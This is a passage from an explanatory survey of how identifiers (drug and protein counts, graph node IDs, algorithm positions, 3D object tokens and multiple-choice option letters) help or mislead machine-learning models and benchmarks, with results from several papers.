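On a dataset of drugs and target proteins, models that used the degree ratio of only the drug or only the protein did about as well as leading methods in an ordinary test. On the balanced test, their scores fell close to chance, and the score of MIDTI, a specialised neural network, dropped sharply towards theirs. Using other measures of ranking quality instead of the AUC did not reveal the problem in the ordinary test.

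The same problem appeared in five datasets of viruses and their hosts. The drop was smaller in a three-input task, predicting whether two drugs work better together on a given cancer cell line. The entities in that dataset were more evenly balanced, and its negative pairs came from experiments. In the drug and protein data, every pair without a recorded interaction counted as negative, so a protein's record probably partly reflected how much it had been studied.

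### When identifier counts are legitimate evidence

*Distribution-based aggregation for relational learning with identifier attributes*, by Claudia Perlich and Foster Provost (2006), argues for using such counts. It presents ACORA, a system that builds model inputs from the identifiers of related objects. Two years later, Perlich's team won the KDD Cup with the help of patient numbers.

The main example is a shop that wants to predict which customers will respond to an offer. The customer's own number would be removed, because each customer has a different one and a model could only memorise it. The identifiers of the books a customer has bought can help with the prediction, because many customers buy the same book. For example, someone who has bought a certain cookery book may be more likely to join a cookbook club.

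ACORA first calculates how often each book appears, on average, in the purchases of customers with a positive label. It then uses the cosine to measure how closely a customer's purchases resemble this average. The cosine is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when there are no books in common. Perlich and Provost give a small example with four customers.

| Customer | Books bought | Label | Similarity to positive customers |
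|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 523 | 0 | 0.41 |
| C2 | 231, 523, 856 | 1 | 0.94 |
| C3 | 231 | 1 | 0.82 |
| C4 | 475, 673, 856, 937 | 0 | 0.20 |

The positive customers bought book 231 an average of once each, and books 523 and 856 an average of 0.5 times each. C3's single purchase is therefore closer to the average than C1's.

With so few customers, the result is partly circular because C2 and C3 contributed to the average. ACORA avoids this by calculating the averages from half of the training data and fitting the model to the other half.

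Perlich and Provost tested the method on eight datasets, three of them artificial. Counting only the ten most common identifiers gave an AUC of 0.74 on CORA, a collection of research papers, while ACORA's similarity measures gave 0.97. The similarity measures also raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.95 on data about e-book customers, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 on data about companies' initial public offerings.

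They attribute the gains to the fact that an identifier stands for everything about an object, including properties that nobody recorded. In two of the artificial datasets, the answer depended on hidden properties of the related objects. ACORA still reached an AUC of 0.92, because objects with the same hidden properties tended to occur with the same answers.

A protein's degree ratio also summarizes how often an identifier has occurred with each answer, so the calculation alone is not enough to tell whether the evidence is legitimate. Counts are legitimate when the same entities will occur in use and the same counts, gathered in the same way, will be available for them. A bookshop meets this condition if its future customers buy many of the same books. A phone company looking for fraud can meet it too, since fraudulent accounts may keep calling numbers that other fraudulent accounts have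 called.

The test has to match that use. ACORA's test customers were new, but they could have bought the same books as the training customers, so its scores would not apply to a shop that replaced its whole stock. Park and Marcotte accept ordinary random splits if researchers want predictions only about pairs of proteins that appear in the training data and state this limitation.

The Quora counts fail the condition even if the same questions come up again, because they include pairs that the company added to balance the dataset. A working system would not receive questions in those proportions. The entity counts in news articles meet the condition because a model can count the names in any new article. A system built only to guess the subject of a summary could reasonably use these entity counts, although they would still weaken a test of reading comprehension.

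Ahmadian and colleagues agree that a degree ratio can carry real biological information, for instance about proteins that bind to many different molecules, and they recommend using the balanced test alongside the ordinary one. But they warn that even when the count is reliable, a model that depends on it can miss the cases that matter most. If a protein has very few known drugs, a model that relies on the protein's record will reject every new candidate, including the few that would bind.

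## Identifiers that a model needs: graph nodes, positions and object tokens

In most of the benchmarks described so far, a model could have done the intended task without the identifiers. A radiologist does not need a patient's number to read an X-ray. The entity markers in the news test were an exception, because each answer was a marker. Identifiers are necessary when the objects in a task are otherwise identical, or when the answer has to name one of them. A good model for such a task uses the identifiers to tell objects apart, but reaches the same conclusion whichever identifiers the objects have.

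### How a message-passing network works

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, with links between them, called edges. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is poisonous.

The most common kind is a message-passing network. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as a code for the type of atom. In each layer of the network, every node collects its neighbours' current lists and uses them to update its own. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, describe the update as two functions:

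new *h*(*i*) = COMBINE(old *h*(*i*), AGGREGATE{old *h*(*j*) for every neighbour *j* of node *i*}).

Here *h*(*i*) is the list of node *i*. AGGREGATE is a function, such as the sum or the maximum, that ignores the order of the neighbours. COMBINE is usually a small neural network whose internal numbers are set by training. After the last layer, the network makes a prediction about a node from that node's list, or about the whole graph from all the lists together.

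### Six nodes in a ring or in two triangles

Suppose one graph is a ring of six nodes and another is two separate triangles. Both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. If every node starts with the number 1, and each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own, every node in both graphs has 3 after one layer and 9 after two.

Using a different function doesn't help, because in each layer every node has the same list and receives two copies of it. All twelve nodes therefore stay identical, and the network must give the same answer for both graphs, even if the question is whether the graph contains a triangle.

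This limit applies to many other pairs of graphs. Colour refinement, also known as the 1-Weisfeiler–Leman test, is a standard procedure for comparing graphs. It repeatedly recolours each node based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Gonon and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that if colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs, message-passing networks cannot distinguish them either.

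Identifiers solve the problem. Suppose the ring's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 in order, and the triangles' nodes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. In the ring, node 1 has neighbours 2 and 6. Node 2 is linked only to 1 and 3, so node 1's neighbours are not linked to each other. In the triangle, node 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, which are linked, so node 1 lies on a triangle. The same reasoning works with any six different numbers.

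*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A network that takes the maximum over a node's neighbours cannot distinguish a node with one neighbour from a node with two identical neighbours. With identifiers, it can subtract the smallest identifier among the neighbours from the largest. The difference depends on the identifiers, but it is above zero exactly when the node has at least two neighbours.

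In theory, identifiers remove almost all the limits on what message-passing networks can compute. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) credits Andreas Loukas with the proof that such a network can compute anything a computer can if it has unique identifiers and enough layers and numbers per node. Gonon and colleagues prove a related result for graphs of a fixed size: for any reasonable function of the graph that does not depend on node order, some network with random identifiers can approximate it to any desired accuracy, with probability as close to 1 as desired. These theorems show that a suitable network exists but do not guarantee that training will find it.

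### When two nodes share an identifier

Identifiers don't help in this example if they repeat in the wrong way. Suppose the nodes of the ring are numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and the nodes of each triangle are numbered 1, 2, 3. In both graphs, every node 1 has neighbours 2 and 3, every node 2 has neighbours 1 and 3, and every node 3 has neighbours 1 and 2, so no message-passing network can tell the graphs apart.

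A program could make this mistake by reusing one set of identifiers. Gonon and colleagues point out that a set of *N* unique identifiers does not work for a graph of 2*N* nodes if each identifier has to label two nodes.

Even one collision can cause several errors. In a six-node ring numbered 1, 2, 3, 1, 5, 6, only two opposite nodes share an identifier. Node 2 has neighbours 1 and 3, and node 3 is also linked to the other node numbered 1. A network that checks for links between a node's neighbours would wrongly classify node 2 as part of a triangle. It would make the same mistake with nodes 3, 5 and 6, so it would be wrong about four of the six nodes.

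The usual way to avoid collisions is to give each node a random number between 0 and 1. Gonon and colleagues show that if the network can only distinguish *M* equal intervals within that range, *N* nodes all fall in different intervals with a probability of at least 1 − *N*²/*M*. For 100 nodes and a million intervals, that is at least 99%. The collision formula for random identifiers gives about 99.5%, so the bound is conservative.

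### A formal definition of identifier invariance

A model has identifier invariance if its output stays the same when someone consistently renames the identifiers. Let *G* be a graph, *X* the ordinary information about its nodes, and *I* and *I*′ two assignments of unique identifiers. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, call a model *f* invariant on *G* if

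*f*(*G*, *X*, *I*) = *f*(*G*, *X*, *I*′)

for every *X*, *I* and *I*′. If two assignments lead to different answers about the same graph, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

When the answer is an identifier, the output should change along with the names. If a model answers "object 7" and someone changes that object's number to 12, the model should answer "object 12". Its choice of object is then invariant to the renaming, even though the text of its answer changes.

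A model is invariant if it ignores the identifiers or uses them only to check whether two nodes are the same. A model can also be invariant on some graphs but not others. To prove this, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues construct a function that returns a property of the graph for graphs in one set and the sum of the identifiers for all other graphs. If the first set is the training data, no test on the training data can reveal that the function depends on the identifiers elsewhere.

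Soeteman and colleagues also prove that, for one class of networks, no algorithm can always determine from a network's design whether it is invariant. These networks take the maximum over neighbours and can use functions with sudden jumps. Researchers therefore usually test invariance by changing the identifiers and running the network again.

### Which layers have to be invariant

Making every layer invariant to the identifiers is a natural way to build an invariant network, but it removes their whole benefit, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024). If the first layer's output does not depend on the identifiers, a network without them could have computed the same output. Each later layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the same is true of the whole network.

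The paper also proves that it can be enough to make only the last of three layers invariant. Such a network can detect whether a node lies on a triangle, which no message-passing network without identifiers can do. The 2025 paper gives this construction:

- In layer 1, each node adds up codes for its neighbours' identifiers. The sum is in effect a list of its neighbours.
- In layer 2, each node compares its list with those of its neighbours and measures how much they overlap.
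- In layer 3, the network answers yes if the total overlap is above a threshold, and no otherwise.

In the ring numbered from 1 to 6, node 1's list is {2, 6} and its neighbours' lists are {1, 3} and {1, 5}, so the overlap is zero. In the triangle, node 1's list is {2, 3}. It shares one entry with node 2's list, {1, 3}, and one with node 3's, {1, 2}, so the overlap is two. Changing the identifiers changes the numbers in layers 1 and 2 but not the final answer.

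The construction needs at least as many numbers per node as the graph has nodes, so it is a proof of what is possible, not a practical design. It also needs an assumption about the identifiers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state that it works for any set of unique identifiers, but this conflicts with a theorem by Soeteman and colleagues. The theorem implies that a network cannot detect triangles correctly for every set of unique identifiers if it adds up neighbours' lists and uses only continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input has only a small effect on the output.

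Numbering the ring's nodes 1, 2, 3, 1.001, 2.001, 3.001 shows why. These identifiers are unique, so an invariant network should find no triangle. But as the gap of 0.001 shrinks, the numbering approaches 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which would make the ring indistinguishable to the network from a triangle numbered 1, 2, 3. If the network's output for the triangle is above zero, meaning that it detects a triangle, its output for the ring will also be above zero once the gap is small enough.

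The difficulty disappears if any two identifiers must differ by some minimum amount, as numbers with a fixed number of decimal places do. Soeteman and colleagues prove that continuous networks can then answer any yes/no question about a node if the answer depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of that node. The 2024 theorem therefore holds in practice, but a network may need very sharp thresholds if random identifiers can be close together.

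### Redrawing the identifiers during training

Many researchers have hoped that giving each node new random identifiers throughout training would teach networks invariance. A network cannot memorise which identifier goes with which answer if the identifiers keep changing.

To test this, the 2025 paper introduces the invariance ratio. For one input, it is the share of random identifier assignments that lead to the model's most common answer. If a model answers yes for 7,000 of 10,000 assignments, its ratio is 0.7. The highest possible ratio is 1, and the lowest is 1 divided by the number of possible answers. The ratio for a dataset is the average over its examples.

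Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained three widely used architectures, GraphConv, GIN and GAT, on four public datasets. One is a citation network, where the task is to predict each paper's subject. The other three contain molecules, and the tasks are to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating, whether it can pass from the blood into the brain, and whether it binds to BACE1, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Each node's identifier was 64 random numbers. After each of the 500 passes through the training data, they estimated the invariance ratio from 10,000 new identifier assignments per example.

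None of the networks became invariant. Most ratios were fairly high at first and fell during training, which suggests that the networks increasingly relied on the particular identifiers. The trends were the same with eight random numbers per node instead of 64, and with a different penalty on large internal numbers.

Another architecture, TransformerConv, had an average training-data ratio of 0.79 for the HIV task but only 0.50 for the blood–brain task. With two possible answers, 0.50 is the minimum, so the random identifiers in effect picked each answer at random.

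Redrawing can also fail in the opposite way, when a network learns to ignore its identifiers. This apparently happened in the 2024 paper to a GraphConv network that had to decide whether nodes lay on triangles. With redrawn identifiers, its predictions became almost fully invariant, but it was 74.9% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the same network without identifiers. A high invariance ratio therefore doesn't prove that a network uses its identifiers well, since even a network that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 1.

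Redrawing the identifiers sometimes works. GraphConv with redrawn identifiers reached almost 100% test accuracy on two artificial datasets containing pairs of graphs that ordinary message-passing networks cannot distinguish, though it needed long training. The identifiers were essential on these datasets, but a network could do fairly well without them on the molecule datasets.

### Training the network to be invariant

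Both papers by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose adding a penalty for dependence on the identifiers. The method is called SIRI in the 2024 paper and ICON in the 2025 paper. For each training example, it draws two sets of identifiers and runs the network with both. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the numbers in the last layer of the two runs, training minimises

error on the task + (average squared difference between *H*₁ and *H*₂).

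The penalty applies only to the last layer, in line with the theorems, so earlier layers can still use the identifiers.

The 2025 paper tested ICON with five architectures on six datasets. The table shows the GraphConv results. The scores are accuracy for the citation and Squirrel networks, AUC multiplied by 100 for the molecules, and a measure of how highly the model ranks true links for the collaboration network.

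| Dataset | No identifiers | Redrawn identifiers | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 72.1 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| HIV | 70.3 | 56.4 | 68.6 |
| BACE1 | 62.6 | 52.3 | 65.7 |
| Blood–brain | 63.4 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| Collaborations | 46.2 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Squirrel | 32.4 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

Redrawn identifiers lowered every score in the table. ICON did better than redrawn identifiers in all 30 combinations of architecture and dataset, and better than no identifiers in 23. It also raised the invariance ratio throughout, in some cases to 1.

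ICON's benefit over using no identifiers is less certain than its benefit over redrawing them. Each score is an average of only three training runs, which often differed by a point or two, so some of the smaller gains may be chance. The largest improvement over redrawing was 22.1 points, for GAT on the HIV task, but most of that only recovered what GAT had lost from redrawing. GAT scored 72.6 without identifiers, 54.5 with redrawn ones and 76.6 with ICON.

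The triangle task gives clearer evidence because it requires identifiers. The researchers generated 100-node graphs by adding one node at a time, each with two edges in the training graphs. They tested the networks on new graphs of the same kind and on denser ones, in which each new node came with three edges.

| Architecture and test graphs | No identifiers | Redrawn identifiers | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
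| GraphConv, same kind | 75.4% | 74.9% | 88.5% |
| GraphConv, denser | 53.7% | 57.0% | 78.2% |
| GIN, same kind | 76.1% | 72.2% | 91.0% |
| GIN, denser | 56.3% | 55.0% | 71.2% |
| GAT, same kind | 75.0% | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| GAT, denser | 56.1% | 58.9% | 79.3% |

ICON's large gains on the denser graphs suggest that the networks had learned something closer to the real rule, though not the three-layer construction itself, which would have given the right answer every time. In the 2024 paper, GraphConv's scores rose a little further, to 90.1% and 79.7%, when the researchers drew several alternative sets of identifiers and trained on the one that changed the output most.

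Gonon and colleagues instead suggest running the network with several sets of identifiers and averaging the outputs. Averaging over every possible ordering of the nodes would make the result exactly invariant, but ten nodes already have 3,628,800 orderings. Averaging over a few random assignments is feasible, but the result is only approximately invariant.

### Evenly spaced positions in the CLRS benchmark

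The CLRS benchmark tests whether neural networks can learn 30 classical algorithms, such as those for sorting lists or finding the shortest path through a graph. Each problem is represented as a graph. In the original version, networks train mostly on problems with 16 nodes and are tested on problems with 64, so a high score requires a method that works on larger problems than most of those in training.

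Each node's inputs include a position number, which is (*i* − 1)/*n* for node *i* in a graph of *n* nodes. For some tasks, such as finding edges whose removal would split a graph, the position serves only to tell nodes apart.

For other algorithms, the order of the positions affects the answer. Depth-first search follows one path through a graph as far as possible before turning back, and the benchmark's version always takes the unexplored neighbour with the lowest position. Swapping two positions can therefore change the correct answer, so positions are not arbitrary identifiers. Their exact values are still arbitrary, since moving three nodes from 0, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0, 0.33 and 0.67 leaves the answer unchanged. A model should therefore be invariant to any change that keeps the order, which Soeteman and colleagues discuss as a weaker form of identifier invariance.

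Evenly spaced positions make it easy to learn a rule that depends on their values. In a problem with 16 nodes, the next node is always 1/16 further along, so a network could learn to find it by adding 1/16. With 64 nodes, this rule would move four nodes ahead instead of one.

In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) show the effect without changing the size of the problem. Their network learned to run depth-first search perfectly on graphs of 16 nodes. They then tested it on graphs made from the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph and the links among them. The network failed on these graphs, which were like those in training except that the positions ran from 0 to about 0.25 instead of from 0 to about 1.

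Unlike the shortcuts based on patient numbers and document codes, this one lowers the benchmark score, because the CLRS test set changes the spacing and the learned rule no longer works.

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, replaced the positions in training with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted so that the nodes kept their order. They report that this helped notably with algorithms such as string matching, which involves finding a short pattern in a longer text. In the original training data, the pattern always had four characters and the whole problem had 20, so a network could learn where the pattern began. In the test data, both lengths are four times as great.

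The average score over the 30 algorithms was 76.0%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier network. This gain came from many changes, including more varied training data and a new architecture. In tests of individual changes, the largest effect came from no longer giving the network the correct intermediate steps during training.

Mahdavi and colleagues measured the effect of the positions separately. They trained on 100,000 graphs per task and kept the evenly spaced positions in the test. They used random positions for only about half of the training graphs, because training took longer to converge with them. The table shows the test scores for seven tasks in which the order of the positions matters.

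| Task | Evenly spaced | Random, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 25.4% | 31.7% |
| Maximum subarray | 26.6% | 47.9% |
| Shortest paths in a graph without cycles | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| String matching | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Matrix chain order | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| Topological sort | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 60.5% | 66.2% |

The average rose from 69.2% to 71.1% across the 24 tasks that remained after merging those with the same inputs and outputs. Three other architectures gained between 2.3 and 3.6 points.

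Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. String matching did not improve at all, although Ibarz and colleagues had singled it out. They had also varied the length of the pattern during training, which may have been necessary for the random positions to help. Depth-first search stayed below 32%, so the spacing was only part of what made larger graphs difficult.

### Object tokens in 3D scenes

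Language models that answer questions about 3D scenes need identifiers to refer to objects. If a room contains six similar chairs, "the chair" could mean any of them, and "the rightmost chair" depends on where the viewer stands.

*Chat-Scene++* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first divides a scan of a room into objects. It gives each object an arbitrarily numbered identifier, a text token such as OBJ013, followed by two tokens that encode the object's shape and appearance. A user can then ask for the bin closest to OBJ013, and the model can reply with the bin's identifier.

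Huang and colleagues trained versions of the model with different kinds of identifiers to measure how much the identifiers help. In ScanRefer, the model has to find the object that fits a description, and in Multi3DRefer there can be several such objects. A prediction counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true regions is more than half of the total space they cover. In SQA3D, the model answers questions about a scene in a few words.

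| Identifiers | ScanRefer | Multi3DRefer | SQA3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary text | 49.2 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed random numbers | 48.3 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Learned tokens, fixed order | 52.6 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| Learned tokens, random order | 53.4 | 58.7 | 55.8 |

Without identifiers, the score on ScanRefer was less than half that of the best version. Part of this drop came from a harder task. The version without identifiers had to produce the coordinates of a box around the object, whereas a model with identifiers only has to choose from a list of objects that another program has already outlined. On SQA3D, where the model does not have to point to an object, the difference was only 5.8 points.

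These results show that the identifiers are useful, but they are not evidence of a leak. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from document images, a fall in accuracy was a warning sign, because nobody needs the code to recognise that a document is a letter. In a 3D scene, the model uses the identifier to give its answer, much like an option letter in a multiple-choice test. Removing the identifiers would lower the score even if every identifier were equally likely to be correct.

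If the identifiers leaked information, a model would find the right object more often because of the object's number. Huang and colleagues report that the identifiers were unevenly distributed in the annotations for the object-finding tasks, so a model trained with a fixed order could have learned to favour certain numbers. Random ordering during training removes that opportunity. If the model's score had depended on favouring those numbers, it should have fallen with random ordering, but it rose by 0.8 points on ScanRefer and 1.0 on Multi3DRefer.

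## Option letters and other labels in tests of language and vision models

Multiple-choice tests label their options with arbitrary identifiers, usually the letters A to D. If an examiner moves the correct text from option B to option D, a model with identifier invariance would still choose that text. The letters are also index-like features, because A normally labels the first option and D the last. A model that often answers "A" might therefore favour either the letter or the position.

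### Skewed answer keys and biased models

Option letters can affect a score through a fault in the data or the model. If some letters are correct more often than others, the answer key leaks information. A model can also be biased toward certain letters regardless of the options' content, even when the key is balanced.

Suppose a model works out the answers to half of the questions and guesses the rest. It guesses A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Its accuracy on the guessed questions is

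sum over letters of (share of the key × share of the guesses).

The table compares its total score with those of two other models that also work out half of the answers. For the other half, one guesses every letter equally often, and the other always guesses the most common letter in the answer key.

| Answer key (A/B/C/D) | Prefers A | Guesses evenly | Guesses the most common letter |
|---|---|---|---|
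| 25/25/25/25 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 40/30/20/10 | 65% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 10/20/30/40 | 60% | 62.5% | 70% |
| All A | 70% | 62.5% | 100% |
| All D | 55% | 62.5% | 100% |

The model that prefers A gains if A is correct more often than the other options and loses if it is correct less often. The model in the last column exploits the leak, so it gains from any uneven answer key. In practice, a preference can also lower the score on a balanced key by outweighing weak evidence for the right option.

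When language models write multiple-choice questions, the correct answers can be unevenly spread across the option letters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that LLaMA models tended to make A the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B or C. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often. A developer can remove this cue by shuffling the options after the model has written them.

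### Letter preferences in early chatbots

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 language models. They gave llama-30B 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each letter was the correct answer to 250 questions, but the model chose A for 34.6% of the questions, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%.

They then moved every correct answer to the same letter. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

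| Model | Original key | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

With the original answer key, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher than llama-30B, but it scored about three points lower when every correct answer was moved to option A. Models were biased toward different letters, even models of different sizes from the same family, so no single answer key would have been fair to all of them.

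Zheng and colleagues tested whether models favour certain letters or certain positions by measuring how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they attached the letters to the options in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, but only 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. This suggests that the model mainly favoured certain letters. Some other models, including llama-30B, still clearly favoured certain positions when the options had no letters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes the direction of the bias as still disputed, with some researchers reporting a preference for A and others for later options.

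### Separating how often answers change from where they land

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) show that a common measure of letter bias mixes two behaviours. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. A question "flips" if the model does not choose the same option text every time.

One example question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The options were rotated so that each appeared at A once, and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A all four times. When heat was not at A, the model still gave it between 32% and 44% of the probability, but it gave more to the option at A.

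A question that does not flip contributes one answer to each letter, so only flipping questions can make the overall letter shares uneven. It follows that

standard deviation of the letter shares = flip rate × skew,

where the flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone. For example, suppose 40% of a model's questions flip and 40% of its answers to them are A, with the rest spread evenly. Overall, it chooses A 31% of the time and each other letter 23% of the time. A model that flips on only 10% of questions, but answers A 85% of the time on those, has exactly the same overall shares.

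Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were most common when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. The skew instead followed the model's general preference for certain letters.

The two behaviours respond to different remedies. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's letter preference from a small sample of questions and divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. Another method presents each question twice, with the options in a given order and then reversed, and picks the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. The table shows their average effects on questions with at least three options. "Accuracy range" is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when all the correct answers are placed at each letter in turn.

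| Remedy | Accuracy range | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe barely changed the flip rate. Combining the two orders removed about a third of the flips, but many of the newly stable answers were wrong, so greater consistency does not necessarily make a model much more accurate.

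### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving every correct answer to one letter. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters on MMLU in English. These models answered without the long reasoning that some can produce first.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Asked to think step by step |
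|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The largest models generally had smaller gaps, and step-by-step answers reduced most of the large ones. In 2023, instructing gpt-3.5-turbo to answer step by step had made little difference. Large gaps remained in some other languages even with step-by-step answers, including 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune, but their evidence on multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models.

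Ok and colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's 2026 models on 535 MMLU questions. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers compared a pair of requests that listed the options in the same order with a pair that listed them in different orders.

| Model | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
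| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed. A cautious statistical test found no letter preference in any of the three models. On this small set of English questions, most of the instability came from randomness in their answers.

### Questions made of random words

Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 56.9 points appeared only after five worked examples, which suggests that models can pick up letter patterns from the prompt. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) isolated this effect with a test called NonsenseQA. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of five to twenty random words, followed by four options of one to six random words each. The correct option is picked at random, so understanding the text can't help, and the chance rate is 25%.

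The researchers showed 13 open models five solved examples before each question. When the correct letters were random, all the models scored about 25%. But when every example and test question had the same correct letter, some models consistently scored about 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed the pattern without mentioning it, while Gemma-3-27B did so less reliably and typically scored around 50%.

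These high scores show that models can exploit a skewed answer key after five examples. Because nonsense questions contain no other evidence about the answer, the scores don't measure how much models rely on such patterns in ordinary tests.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and told the models to write out their chosen option in full. A separate program compared the meaning of each reply with that of each option and selected the closest match. With the same fixed positions, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on NonsenseQA. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B remained well above chance. Writing out the answer helped more than changing the labels, but the two changes worked best together.

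On five real benchmarks, the new format reduced the variance in accuracy between answer positions to 33% of its former value on average, with what the researchers call a minimal loss of accuracy. This corresponds to a fall of about 43% in the standard deviation. The benefit differed between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Variance with dashes ÷ variance with letters |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.11 |
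| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.33 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options per question) | 0.99 |

On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers moved the correct answers in both the examples and the test questions. Part of the improvement therefore came from blocking a pattern they had introduced themselves, so the GPQA figure is probably a better guide to ordinary tests.

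*GYROval* calls reordering the options the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text, because methods such as PriDe need probabilities. Marking the options with dashes instead of letters and matching the model's answer to one of them could also work, since this needs only the model's text.

Neither remedy removes clues in the wording of the options. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, deleted the questions from six benchmarks and showed 17 open models only the options. On ARC, the models still averaged 38.37% accuracy, and 38.19% when the options were shuffled. Letter preferences therefore explain little of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing. Cao and colleagues attribute this excess mainly to test questions in the models' training data.

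### When a readable label is part of the question

Replacing letters with dashes removes no information about the task, because the text of each option remains. In other tests, the model receives only a label for each option. Decision models, such as the Jev model that Larson and Leach tested, take a text and return a probability for each of several named options. A bank might use one to sort customers' messages under names such as "top_up_failed" and "pending_top_up".

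Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, replaced readable names with cryptic codes and gave the models no other description of the options. Jev's accuracy fell by 82.7 points on three public datasets, from 86.7% to about 4%, and by 85.6 points on four private ones. Six other decision models lost an average of 83.4 points on the public datasets and 81.6 on the private ones.

These losses are not evidence of a shortcut, because the model needed the names to tell what the options meant. Swapping "top_up_failed" and "pending_top_up" would change which one was correct, so the names were not arbitrary identifiers.

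One of the private datasets lists 24 invented software tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue", which combine an invented brand with a word for what the tool does. Jev did about as well with the descriptive word alone ("Queue") as with the full name. With the brand alone ("Mossgate"), it was 5.8% accurate, compared with 2.8% for cryptic codes and about 4.2% for random guessing. No model could have seen these tools in training, so prior knowledge of them cannot explain the results. Adding a one-line description to the full names raised accuracy by 25.0 percentage points.

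Descriptions also made the codes usable. When every option had a description, Jev was 0 to 2.3 points less accurate with codes than with readable names, depending on the data. For the six other models, using codes instead of names changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.4. When the description explains the option, the name is almost an arbitrary identifier. Bodner still recommends readable names as the safer choice, citing research in which decision models followed an option's name even when it conflicted with the option's definition.

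### Distinctive cups in the shell game

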